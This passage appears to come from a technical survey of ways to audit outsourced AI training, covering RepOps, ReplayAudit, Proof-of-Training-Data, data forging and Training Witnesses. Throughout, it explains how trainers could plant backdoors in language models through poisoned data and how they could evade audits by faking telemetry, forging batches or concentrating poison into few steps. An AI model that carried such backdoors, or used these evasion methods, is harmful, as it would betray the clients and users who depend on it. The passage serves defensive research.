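Gensyn released the training code but describes RepOps, the library auditors use to check the model, as proprietary. Auditors therefore depend on software supplied by the party that trained the model. If the library departed from the published recipe in the same way during the original run and the replay, the hashes would still match. There is no evidence that Gensyn has done this, but a client who regards the trainer as a possible attacker can't rule it out by running the trainer's own software.

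Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" how someone could alter a compiler so that it added a backdoor to a login program. The compiler could also add the alteration to any new copy of itself, even one built from clean source code, so a person who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write themselves, however carefully they inspect it. Publishing the source code of RepOps would help, but auditors would still have to trust the compiler and everything else between the code and the chip.

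Yang and colleagues give more benign examples of how these lower layers affect the result. NVIDIA's tools can reorder additions after the programmer has fixed their order, and a driver update can change the last bits of a program's output.

An honest training run could also fail an audit if the auditor uses a newer version of RepOps than the trainer did. Gensyn warns of a similar problem in its documentation for a related product, which uses RepOps to run trained models. One update changed the exact output of a common operation, so some records made with an earlier version may no longer pass verification. Auditors may therefore depend on Gensyn to keep the original version available.

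The evidence would be much stronger if a second library, written by people with no connection to Gensyn, produced the same hashes. Writing one seems feasible because outsiders have already matched arithmetic that its makers did not fully disclose. Badash and colleagues did this for NVIDIA's chips. Yang and colleagues did it for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication, and found a bug in cuBLAS in the process.

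Even with perfect software, an audit can't show that the training data is harmless. Open-1B was trained on about 332 million documents from four public collections of web pages, code and scientific text. Gensyn relied mainly on the collections' own quality checks and added only three simple filters: a minimum score for educational pages, limits on the licence and size of code files, and the removal of empty documents. As later sections discuss, an attacker may need to poison only a small number of documents to plant a backdoor, and an exact replay would reproduce it.

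*OPEN-1B* acknowledges that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, and it claims to detect only backdoors that come from undisclosed data. A complete audit would be a real advance against these, because the trainer could no longer train on a secret document without causing a mismatch. It would also let an investigator who later discovered a backdoor find the step at which the model trained on any suspicious text and examine the checkpoints on either side of it, because no document appears twice in the run.

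Volunteers can audit Open-1B because Gensyn published everything they need. A client with confidential data, such as a hospital or a bank, would have to replay the training steps itself or give its data to an auditor it trusts.

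## ReplayAudit: spot checks on outsourced fine-tuning

Su and colleagues note that organisations in fields such as healthcare and finance typically adapt an existing open model to their own data, because training one from scratch is often impractical. Many providers sell this service as LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines' training service, Tinker, offers only LoRA. In November 2026 Xia and colleagues published ReplayAudit, which audits such jobs by replaying a random sample of the training steps.

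LoRA leaves each of the model's original weight matrices $W_0$ unchanged and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to the original:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor and $r$, the rank, sets the size of the small matrices. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, which Xia and colleagues used, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers.

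This reduces the resources an audit needs, because only the small matrices change during training. A complete checkpoint for a model with 7 billion weights took up about 61 megabytes, while the model itself takes up about 15 gigabytes. Training only these matrices doesn't make backdoors easier to see, however. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRA weights as difficult to inspect directly for hidden behaviour.

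### From agreement to replay

ReplayAudit assumes that the client supplies both the data and the training specification. It has five phases:

1. The client and provider agree on the base model and all the settings, and fix them with a fingerprint. The client also commits to its dataset. They decide in advance how many steps to check and how to choose them.
2. The provider trains the model. At each step it commits to a record of the batch, the training state before and after the step, and three measurements: the loss (the model's error on the batch), the size of the change to the weights, and the learning rate. Each record includes the fingerprint of the previous one, which fixes their order. Every few steps, the provider saves a checkpoint.
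3. The provider seals the run by sending the auditor fingerprints that cover all the records and the final weights. The auditor confirms receipt.
4. A random draw selects the steps to check.
5. For each selected step, the provider hands over the last checkpoint before it and the batches used since then. The auditor repeats the training from that checkpoint and compares the states and measurements with the sealed records. Any mismatch or missing file fails the audit.

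Suppose the provider saves a checkpoint every five steps and the draw selects step 34. The auditor loads the checkpoint from step 30 and repeats steps 31 to 34. If the draw selects step 51, the auditor loads the checkpoint from step 50 and repeats only step 51. It also repeats steps 46 to 50, because it needs the true loss at step 50 to check how much the loss changed.

The records have to cover everything that could affect the result. When Xia and colleagues left the specification's fingerprint out of the records, a provider could swap the base model without detection. When they left out the batch's fingerprint, the provider could use data that the client had never approved.

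The seal also protects the handover, because a client can fingerprint the delivered weights and compare the result with the one in the seal.

### Why the seal comes before the draw

Sealing first stops a provider from doing only the sampled steps honestly, but not if the provider can influence the draw.

Suppose the seal alone determined the sample, and the provider had skipped 50 of 200 steps. A check of 10 steps would catch the provider about 95% of the time. But the provider could work out the sample before sending the seal and, if it included a skipped step, change its records slightly and try again. It would need about 19 attempts on average. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this kind of search in a system that checks the answers of trained models, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

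ReplayAudit concludes that the random numbers must come from outside and that the auditor must accept only one seal per job. A provider that could register several seals and pick one after the draw would have the same advantage as before.

ReplayAudit is designed to take its random numbers from drand, a public service run jointly by organisations including Cloudflare and the Swiss university EPFL. The service aims to produce numbers that none of its operators can predict or bias and that anyone can verify. The auditor uses the first number published after the seal. The prototype that Xia and colleagues tested on language models instead generates its random numbers locally after the seal. This is enough for a client that does its own audit, but it would not convince an outsider in a dispute.

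Storing every checkpoint until a long run ends can take a lot of space. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer commit to one epoch of checkpoints at a time and delete those that the verifier doesn't draw. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But their formula for the chance of detection applies only if the draws stay secret until the trainer has committed to the whole run, because a trainer who has seen all the draws knows that nobody will check the remaining steps.

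### What a checkpoint has to contain

The weights alone don't determine the next training step. ReplayAudit's tests used AdamW, a common optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. With typical settings and a gradient $g$, it updates them as follows:

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,m_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,g, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = 0.999\,v_{\text{old}} + 0.001\,g^2$$

Leaving aside some corrections, the optimizer then changes the weight by $-\eta\, m_{\text{new}}/\sqrt{v_{\text{new}}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step keeps nine-tenths of the old average $m$, so if the current gradient is zero but $m_{\text{old}}$ is 1, $m_{\text{new}}$ is 0.9 and the weight still moves. An auditor who restored only the weights and started the averages at zero would calculate no movement and wrongly accuse an honest provider.

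The state of the random-number generator also matters, because some training methods make random choices at every step. The position in the learning-rate schedule matters because it determines $\eta$.

Checking the full state also guards against tampering with the running averages. A provider that altered them but left the weights alone could steer later steps while still computing each step correctly. Xia and colleagues copied an honest run, altered its averages and recomputed the seal. The auditor rejected the copy because the averages didn't match its own. Such attacks are outside the scope of OVIG, Su and colleagues' method, which compares gradients.

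### What the 7B audit caught

Xia and colleagues tested the full sequence on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. They fine-tuned it for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and decided before training to break the rules in three places:

- At step 19, the provider reported a loss of 1.567 when the true figure was 1.317.
- At step 35, it reported that the weights had not changed, although they had.
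- At step 51, it calculated the update but did not apply it.

The random draw selected steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74, and the auditor checked them in that order. The first seven passed. Step 35 failed because the reported size of the change was 0 and the auditor got 0.085, so the audit stopped there. It caught only that false report, because the draw had not included step 19 and the audit ended before step 51. Xia and colleagues checked those two steps separately, and both failed, as they should have.

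This was a single random draw, so it shows that the system works but not how often it would catch a cheat. Ten steps chosen purely at random would include at least one of the three bad steps about 27% of the time. None of the three violations was a backdoor, and only the skipped update affected the model. The other two were false statements about steps the trainer had run correctly.

The audit took 145 seconds (including the time to load the model), about 40% of the 363 seconds training took, even though it stopped at the eighth of ten selected steps. By then the auditor had replayed 34 steps, some of them more than once. Saving checkpoints more often would shorten the replays but slow down training. Xia and colleagues estimate that saving one every five steps adds about 1% to training time for a 7B model, and that checking ten steps of a 200-step run would then require replaying about 28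 steps, not counting repeats.

### Exact replay and its cost

ReplayAudit has no tolerance for small differences, so it depends on honest replays matching to the last bit. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps (900 on Qwen2.5-7B, 900 on Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B), and every one matched.

The auditor must use the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. Open-1B doesn't have this restriction, but its arithmetic made training several times slower. With a 7B model, ReplayAudit increased running time by 13.4% for training texts of up to 512 tokens, 25.9% for 1,024 and 49.9% for 2,048. The overhead nearly doubled each time the length doubled, so it could be considerably higher for long documents, which Xia and colleagues did not test.

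Almost all of this overhead comes from settings that force the GPU to repeat its operations exactly. Fingerprinting the training state added at most 0.74%, and committing to the records and saving checkpoints added at most 0.20%. The provider bears the overhead throughout training, whether or not anyone audits the run. Accuracy hardly changed, and on the 7B and 8B models the share of next tokens predicted correctly stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training.

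OVIG's tolerance removes the need for matching GPUs. In tests with fixed settings, Su and colleagues found that OVIG wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results.

### Using the provider's measurements to choose steps

A random sample gives every step the same chance of selection. ReplayAudit tries to do better by looking first at steps with unusual measurements, or telemetry. For each step, it takes the change in loss and the size of the weight change, and compares each with the rest of the run:

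$$z = \frac{|x-\text{median}|}{1.4826\,D}$$

Here $x$ is the measurement and $D$ is the median distance of the measurements from their median. A step's score is the sum of its two $z$ values. The auditor uses about 80% of its checks on the 15% of steps with the highest scores and chooses the rest at random from the remaining steps.

In a run of 200 steps with 10 checks, this means choosing 8 of the 30 highest-scoring steps and 2 of the other 192. Suppose there are five bad steps, three of them among the top 30. The chance of selecting at least one is

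$$1-\frac{\binom{27}{8}}{\binom{30}{8}}\cdot\frac{\binom{187}{2}}{\binom{192}{2}} = 64.02\%$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. The first fraction is the chance that all 8 choices from the top 30 miss, and the second is the chance that the other two also miss. With none of the bad steps in the top 30, the first fraction becomes 1 and the result drops to 5.15%. Ordinary random sampling gives 22.83% in both cases.

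Xia and colleagues found both situations in real training. In three 7B runs where the provider quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, three of those five steps ranked in the top 30 every time. In three runs where the provider skipped five updates, zero, one and zero of the skipped steps ranked in the top 30. Skipped updates may be hard to spot because the learning rate falls towards zero during the run, which makes honest updates very small too.

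They then measured how long the audits took on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, over 100 steps. For each kind of tampering, they calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of selecting a bad step.

| Tampering | Checks, random / guided | Median audit time, random / guided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 / 12 | 265.1 s / 134.8 s | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 / 6 | 189.3 s / 62.5 s | −67% |
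| 5 updates skipped | 37 / 46 | 265.1 s / 364.8 s | +38% |

All times are from audits of one honest run, so that no audit stopped early after finding a violation. Audit time fell by a smaller factor than the number of checks because each check can require replaying several steps.

These savings are not yet available to a real client. Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks using the known positions of the bad steps, which a client wouldn't know. If a client chose 12 checks because it expected altered learning rates, and the provider instead skipped five updates that looked ordinary, the chance that the checks would include a skipped update would be only about 11%.

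The provider also writes the measurements that guide the audit, and the auditor can detect a false one only by replaying that step. When Xia and colleagues replaced the measurements at the bad steps with ordinary-looking values, guided sampling on a 200-step run needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random sampling. Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness on small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. None of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish honest runs from fabricated runs that reused genuine measurements, and only repeating the computation exposed the fabrications. Guided sampling may therefore save money when auditing a careless provider, but a client worried about sabotage has little reason to prefer it.

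### When a few bad steps are enough

When an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps at random, a single bad step has a 5.00% chance of selection. With five bad steps, the first escapes selection with probability 190/200, the next with probability 189/199, and so on:

$$1-\frac{190}{200}\cdot\frac{189}{199}\cdot\frac{188}{198}\cdot\frac{187}{197}\cdot\frac{186}{196} = 22.83\%$$

Even if ten steps are bad, the auditor has only a 40.85% chance of selecting at least one of them, so the provider is more likely to escape than not. If only one step is bad, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200 steps to have a 90% chance of selecting it, and repeating the whole run would be simpler.

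Replay does better than these figures suggest, because the auditor also repeats the steps between the preceding checkpoint and the selected step. For five skipped updates, Xia and colleagues calculate a 55% chance that a random audit would replay at least one. That chance depends on where the skipped updates fall between checkpoints.

A large enough penalty could deter a provider that cares only about money. Based on the direct-selection figures, it would have to exceed 19 times the gain from cheating if there is one bad step, and 1.45 times if there are ten. Xia and colleagues did not test penalties.

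Evidence on how many bad steps a backdoor needs is limited. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) poisoned training batches for language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, in what they describe as one-step updates. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the models refused 69% to 88% of ordinary requests that contained the trigger. They also refused 15% to 46% of requests without it, which a client would probably notice. With a tenth of the batch poisoned, they refused 16% to 56% of requests with the trigger and 6% to 11% without it. A single step may be enough for a crude backdoor, but a well-hidden one probably takes more.

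Seddik and colleagues propose a check that reruns only the model's last layers after each training step, which can be three times as fast as the step itself. The check isn't well suited to LoRA, which doesn't adjust the output layer that the check relies on.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In a separate experiment on a partly trained model, the attack needed more poisoned examples overall when each batch contained more of them. They suggest that a model may need a certain number of consecutive training steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. If so, a successful attack must include a minimum number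 of poisoned steps that the auditor could find.

But a fixed number of bad steps is harder to find in a longer run. If a provider slipped unapproved examples into ten steps, 10 checks would include at least one of them 41% of the time in a run of 200 steps and about 5% of the time in a run of 2,000. To keep the same chance of detection, the client would have to increase the number of checks roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

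### Harmful data that the client agreed to

An audit cannot detect poisoned examples that were already in the dataset when the client committed to it. The provider trains on them as instructed, the auditor replays the same examples, and the results match.

Xia and colleagues included this case as a negative control in a simulation of 630,000 audits. The simulated audits never rejected a run for it, however many steps used the harmful data, because the simulation's rules don't count training on agreed data as a violation. When the provider used data that the client had not agreed to, the audits detected it about as often as the formula predicts.

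A client could commit to poisoned data without knowing it. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Similarly, the audit confirms that the provider started from the agreed base model, but that model may already have a backdoor.

The client should also choose the random seed. Xia and colleagues list tampering with randomness as a possible attack but do not test it. Their specification does not list the seed separately, and the provider creates the starting checkpoint. If the agreed settings include the seed, the auditor can recreate that checkpoint and compare it with the provider's.

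### What the client needs to see and own

ReplayAudit does not hide anything from the auditor that a replay requires. The client, or an auditor acting for it, must have:

- the base model's weights and the full specification
- the provider's measurements for every step
- the checkpoints, batches and detailed records needed to replay the selected steps
- the final LoRA weights, to compare with the seal.

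The auditor also needs a GPU with enough memory. In the 7B test, the audit used up to about 72 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than any ordinary gaming card has. A client that outsourced the job because it had no such hardware could rent a machine from a different company, which would then have access to the data. The client could also hire an auditor, but the method assumes that the auditor and provider are not working together.

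Existing services may not give customers enough data to replay training independently. According to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*, Tinker can save the full training state, including the optimizer's running averages, but its download function accepts only exported weights. Customers can resume training from the full state on Tinker, but they cannot use this function to take it elsewhere.

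A provider that keeps its base model secret could not take part in ReplayAudit without revealing the model. AFTune, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, audits such models with secure enclaves, while VeriLoRA uses zero-knowledge proofs to check LoRA training without disclosing the provider's private inputs.

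## Attesting training data: from Proof-of-Training-Data to Training Witnesses

ReplayAudit suits a client that supplies its own training data. When the trainer chooses the data, the client usually has no evidence of what went into the model beyond the trainer's own account. Two methods are meant to provide better evidence. Proof-of-Training-Data, from 2023, checks the checkpoints for traces of the declared data. In Training Witnesses, from September 2026, a program on the trainer's machine signs a record of every training step.

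### Three claims about training data

A trainer can make different kinds of claim about its data:

- **Inclusion:** it used a particular item, such as the safety examples the client paid for.
- **Exclusion:** it did not use a particular item, such as the client's private test questions.
- **Completeness:** it used nothing beyond the set it declared.

A client that fears sabotage needs completeness. Suppose the trainer declares a million documents and secretly adds 250 poisoned ones. Every inclusion check on the declared documents will pass, because the trainer did use them. An exclusion check will find the poisoned documents only if the client asks about the right text, and the client doesn't know what they contain. With a complete list, the client can search for anything it likes and inspect the rest.

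Completeness is also the hardest claim to support, because the evidence has to cover everything that changed the weights during the run.

A complete list of training data can still include harmful data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an attack on decision trees, a simpler kind of model, in which the trainer builds the attack into the declared data and then trains honestly. An audit that only queries the model can't detect this either if the trainer knew the audit questions in advance. The paper also proves that, for one family of statistical tests on the training data, the harmful dataset looks almost the same as the auditor's reference sample.

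### A seed that depends on the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that convinces a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In the paper's version, the trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The client must trust the verifier to keep all of this secret.

Proof-of-learning has to stop only forgers who do less computation than honest training would take. Choi and colleagues want to stop any attacker with feasible computing power, including one who does more computation than honest training would take. They can't prove that their method achieves this, so they test it against a range of attacks.

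The first part of the method takes the choice of random seed largely out of the trainer's hands. The trainer computes the seed from the dataset:

$$s = H\bigl(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, and $\circ$ joins the fingerprints end to end. The trainer picks the 32-bit number $s_{\text{rand}}$ so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and which examples the trainer holds back for validation.

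Changing a single letter in one document therefore changes the order of all the documents. A trainer that declares a false dataset after training will get an order that doesn't fit its checkpoints. The trainer also has to choose its data before it knows the weights at any step, so it can't design examples to push them in a chosen direction, the way some forgers of training logs had.

This should also make it harder for the trainer to hide a backdoor in the random numbers, an attack Goldwasser and colleagues described. The trainer can try about 4.3 billion values of $s_{\text{rand}}$ for each dataset, but it can't choose the random numbers directly.

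### What a model remembers of recent data

The second part of the method tests whether the checkpoints fit the declared data. A model tends to do slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on similar examples it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for an example $d$ and weights $W$ as

$$M(d,W) = \bigl(\text{average loss on held-out examples}\bigr) - \bigl(\text{loss on } d\bigr)$$

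Memorization, $M$, is the model's average loss on held-out text minus its loss on a training example $d$. If those losses are 3.2 and 3.1, $M$ is 0.1. In the Proof-of-Training-Data experiments, $M$ peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on an example and then gradually faded. The verifier can therefore sample 1% of each segment of the data and check that $M$ peaks just after the trainer claims to have used that segment.

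The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The effect also appeared in the Pythia models, which have up to a billion weights. It was clearer in the larger Pythia models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

A variation on this test estimates how much declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier calculates how much $M$ rose for each example during a segment and finds the level below which 10% of held-out examples fall. Suppose that only 1% of the segment's examples would fall below that level after honest training. If the trainer skipped half the segment, the skipped half should behave like held-out data, so about 5.5% of the examples will fall below it:

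$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 5.5\%$$

Dividing by 10% gives 55%, an estimated upper limit on the share that the trainer skipped. In tests where the trainer skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the estimates consistently separated tampered segments from honest ones. Because the estimate is only an upper limit, the verifier still has to repeat a suspicious segment to confirm that the trainer skipped anything.

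The method also caught trainers that joined two separate runs and presented them as one, which could conceal any data used in the second run before the join. The weights jump at the join, and checkpoints after it show no memory of the segments before it. A trainer can smooth the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, but these don't show the expected memory of the data they were supposedly trained on.

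The memorization tests take about 1.3% as much computation as training. Repeating suspicious segments takes additional computation, and each of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run is almost 6% of the training.

### Additions too small to notice

The memorization test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't have the extra examples to test. Even when the trainer added 50% more data to a segment, the test showed nothing unusual.

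The verifier can instead look at how far the weights moved. In the GPT-2 experiments, each segment had about 490 million tokens. The weights moved noticeably further than usual when Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% of computer code, which is less like the rest of the data. A verifier would notice the larger movement, rerun the training for that segment and get different weights. But Choi and colleagues say that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations or spot inserted backdoors".

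The 5% addition was about 25 million tokens. Two years later, Souly and colleagues found that a simple backdoor could need far fewer tokens. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. It did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

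The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer than the 5% addition. They made up one in every 620,000 training tokens for the 13-billion-weight model. Larger models usually train on more data, so a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes harder to find by looking for unusual movement in the weights.

The figure of 250 may not apply to more harmful backdoors. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, notes that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

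*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested a backdoor closer to what a saboteur might want. It made models trained to issue commands on a computer download and run an attacker's program. Poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens in the first stage of training, and the later stages used only clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

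The success rate stayed above zero when the poison was only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. A reliable backdoor of this kind may therefore need much more than 250 documents. But even 0.1% is a fiftieth of the smaller addition that Choi and colleagues tested, so their method offers little protection in either case.

### Whether two datasets can explain the same model

An exact replay of the log should expose undeclared data, unless two different batches could produce the same training step. A trainer could then keep its true checkpoints and replace the poisoned batches in the log with harmless ones. Researchers call this data forging.

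*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute about how serious a problem data forging is. Thudi and colleagues, who introduced the attack, found replacement batches that changed the weights in nearly the same way as the originals. They and two later groups argued that a verifier could mistake the remaining difference for ordinary rounding error. Baluta and colleagues countered that a verifier with the original seed, software and hardware should accept no error, and proved that the existing attacks can't meet that standard.

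Suliman and colleagues considered zero error unrealistic for verifiers without the original hardware, so they measured how large honest errors are. They trained four small networks, ranging from 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, and repeated the training steps ten times. They compared the largest honest errors with those from the published forging attacks.

Attacks that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and at least 100 times the largest in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format. A verifier who had measured honest errors carefully would therefore have caught these forgeries.

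A trainer hiding one poisoned document needs to replace only one example in a batch, which is easier than replacing the whole batch. With batches of 100 and bfloat16 arithmetic, the errors from forging were sometimes no larger than those from honest training. The attack was unreliable because the error varied greatly with the example and the stage of training, and a trainer would have to succeed every time the poisoned example occurred. Still, it gives a client reason to be cautious about the more reassuring results for whole batches.

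As in proof-of-learning, the verifier also has to set a tolerance. In one test, repeating a step on the same type of GPU gave errors of about $10^{-8}$, but an honest run on a different type could differ by $10^{-6}$. A tolerance based on the verifier's own machine would therefore be a hundred times too strict.

If every honest replay matches exactly, as Gensyn reports for Open-1B, a forger needs a different batch that produces exactly the same change. Suliman and colleagues studied this for fully connected networks, a simple design in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They proved that exact forging is impossible when each batch has one example. With larger batches, infinitely many alternatives exist if

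$$db > d_1(d+b)$$

where $b$ is the number of examples in a batch, $d$ is the number of input values in each, and $d_1$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. For 32 images of 784 pixels and a layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. The forger then has more pixel values to adjust than conditions to satisfy.

However, each pixel in a real image can take only 256 levels, and the mathematical solutions usually require other values. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a solution that uses only the allowed levels, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be infeasible. A seed that depends on the data adds another obstacle, since replacing one document changes the order of the rest.

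### Why membership inference is not proof

A client without the checkpoints might try to work out from the finished model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular document. This is called membership inference, and some researchers have proposed using it as evidence in copyright disputes. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can't provide convincing proof.

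A typical test measures the model's loss on the document and treats an unusually low loss as a sign of training. To know what is unusual, the investigator needs the test's false positive rate, the chance that it would implicate a model that never trained on the document:

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr\bigl[\,T(f,x)\in S \mid f \text{ trained without } x\,\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the document, $T$ is the measurement, and $S$ is the set of results the investigator would count as proof. Measuring this rate directly would require training many models on the same data without $x$. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data and couldn't afford the training.

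Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from documents that the model can't have seen, such as news published after its training. But newer documents discuss newer events, so they may be harder for a model for that reason alone. Unpublished drafts avoid the difference in dates, but once the final article appears, other people may quote or discuss it, and the model can learn about it from them.

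Zhang and colleagues describe three approaches that can work. In the first, the owner adds something random to the document before publishing it. For example, a news site might give each article a random nine-digit number, then compare the model's loss on the real number with its loss on all other possible numbers. If the model never trained on the article, the chance that the real number has one of the $k$ lowest losses among $N$ possibilities is at most $k/N$, so it would rank in the top 1,000 of a billion with a probability of at most one in a million. The other two approaches are to add a hidden watermark to the data and to show that the model reproduces long passages it would be very unlikely to write by chance.

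These approaches can support a claim that a model trained on particular data, but they can't show that it trained on nothing else. Finding no trace of a document doesn't prove it was excluded, since a model can train on a document and retain little of it.

Proof-of-Training-Data has a firmer basis than ordinary membership inference because the seed assigns examples to segments at random. The verifier can therefore compare each segment's examples with a fair sample from elsewhere in the run.

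### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims to let readers of machine-learning papers check what data a model was trained on without repeating the training. For example, a researcher could show that the test questions were not in the training set. But it assumes that the trainer is malicious and controls its own scripts, data, memory and storage.

A separate program, the prover, runs on the trainer's machine and handles each training step as follows:

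1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch.
2. The trainer carries out the step, and the prover records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The prover computes a random number from the record so far. In the main tests, this gave each step a 1% chance of a replay.
4. If the number selects the step, the prover repeats it with the recorded batch and compares the results.

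As in ReplayAudit, each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, and the trainer commits to its results before the draw. The prover also signs each record, with a new key for each step.

The verifier issues a single-use number for each run and counts an abandoned run as a failure, so a trainer can't keep restarting until the random draw misses its bad steps.

The trainer has to declare the code that performs a training step, and Liu and Sharma limit the code's size. Without a limit, the trainer could hide training data in the code and train on it without listing it in any batch.

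Because the replay happens on the trainer's own machine, different types of GPU don't cause a mismatch. The verifier only needs to check the finished record, which takes a small, constant amount of memory no matter how long the run was. However, the verifier has to trust a replay it didn't perform.

### Fingerprinting the weights

The prover multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a narrow random matrix $Q$ and hashes the much smaller product, $\theta Q$, because hashing all the weights at every step would be slow.

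Suppose one row of $\theta$ has three weights, and $Q$ has a single column containing 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Adding 3 to the first weight raises the result by 2, which changes the fingerprint. To leave the fingerprint unchanged, the trainer must alter at least two weights, for example by adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. In general, if $Q$ has $\ell$ columns, a hidden change must alter at least $\ell+1$ weights in a row.

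During a replay, the prover also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly. The more weights the trainer alters, the more likely this check is to find one of them. If a hidden change alters $G$ of the model's $N$ weights and the prover replays each step with probability $p$, the chance of catching it is at least about

$$p\cdot\frac{G}{N}$$

If a trainer secretly changes 1,000 of a model's 2 billion weights, a 1% replay rate guarantees only a one-in-200-million chance of detection. The proof therefore gives almost no protection against a trainer that can find a small, harmful change the fingerprint misses.

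An ordinary training step on undeclared data is much easier to catch because it changes a large share of the weights and almost certainly changes the fingerprint. If the prover replays that step, the results won't match.

Liu and Sharma also tested whether a trainer could train honestly and then alter the final weights. The matrix $Q$ appears in the record, so the trainer knows what the fingerprint measures. They tried to make a model with 100 million weights behave differently on chosen sequences while keeping its ordinary behaviour and its fingerprint unchanged. The fingerprint exposed every altered model in the results they plotted. This is encouraging, but a trainer could search for such alterations in other ways.

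### Asking what the trainer used

The prover hashes each batch as a whole and uses a faster kind of hash for every run of $L$ consecutive tokens in it. To check whether a passage was used in training, the client computes the passage's hashes and looks for them in the record. A match indicates that the trainer used the passage, and no match supports a claim that it was excluded.

The search finds only exact matches at least $L$ tokens long. A trainer that paraphrased a forbidden document would leave different fingerprints, so a negative result does not rule out close copies.

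The chain of records provides the evidence for completeness. Each step must start from the weights the previous step produced, and the client can check that the delivered weights match a checkpoint in the record. Any undeclared training should therefore appear as a break in the chain or as a step that doesn't match its batch.

A client with only the weights and the record can ask about texts it already has, such as its test questions. To check the whole declared dataset, it needs the data as well. It also needs the starting weights, because they could already contain a backdoor and Training Witnesses makes no claim about them.

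### Detection and cost in the tests

Liu and Sharma tested trainers that added, removed or replaced training sequences. Replaying 1% of steps was almost certain to detect amounts of tampering that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. The results closely matched the theoretical rates. The memorization test from Proof-of-Training-Data could not reliably detect added sequences.

These tests spread the tampering evenly across the run. If 250 poisoned documents each fall in a different step, the chance of replaying at least one of those steps is

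$$1-0.99^{250} \approx 92\%$$

If the trainer could fit all the poison into ten steps, the chance of detecting it would be only about 10%. A client can raise the replay rate, but this places a greater burden on the trainer.

The performance tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the reference run, which split a model with 2.02 billion weights across two GPUs, Training Witnesses increased running time by a factor of at most 1.19 and memory use by a factor of at most 1.11. Open-1B had a larger slowdown, about 6.7 times, but allows audits on different hardware.

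Liu and Sharma measured these overheads over 100 million tokens of training. A model of this size would need about 40 billion tokens by the common rule of 20 tokens per weight. The average overhead per step may well stay the same over a full run, but the tests don't cover the failures and restarts that a long run can involve.

### A trusted program on an untrusted machine

All this evidence depends on the prover, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. If the trainer can change the prover or extract its signing keys, it can produce a valid record of a run that never happened.

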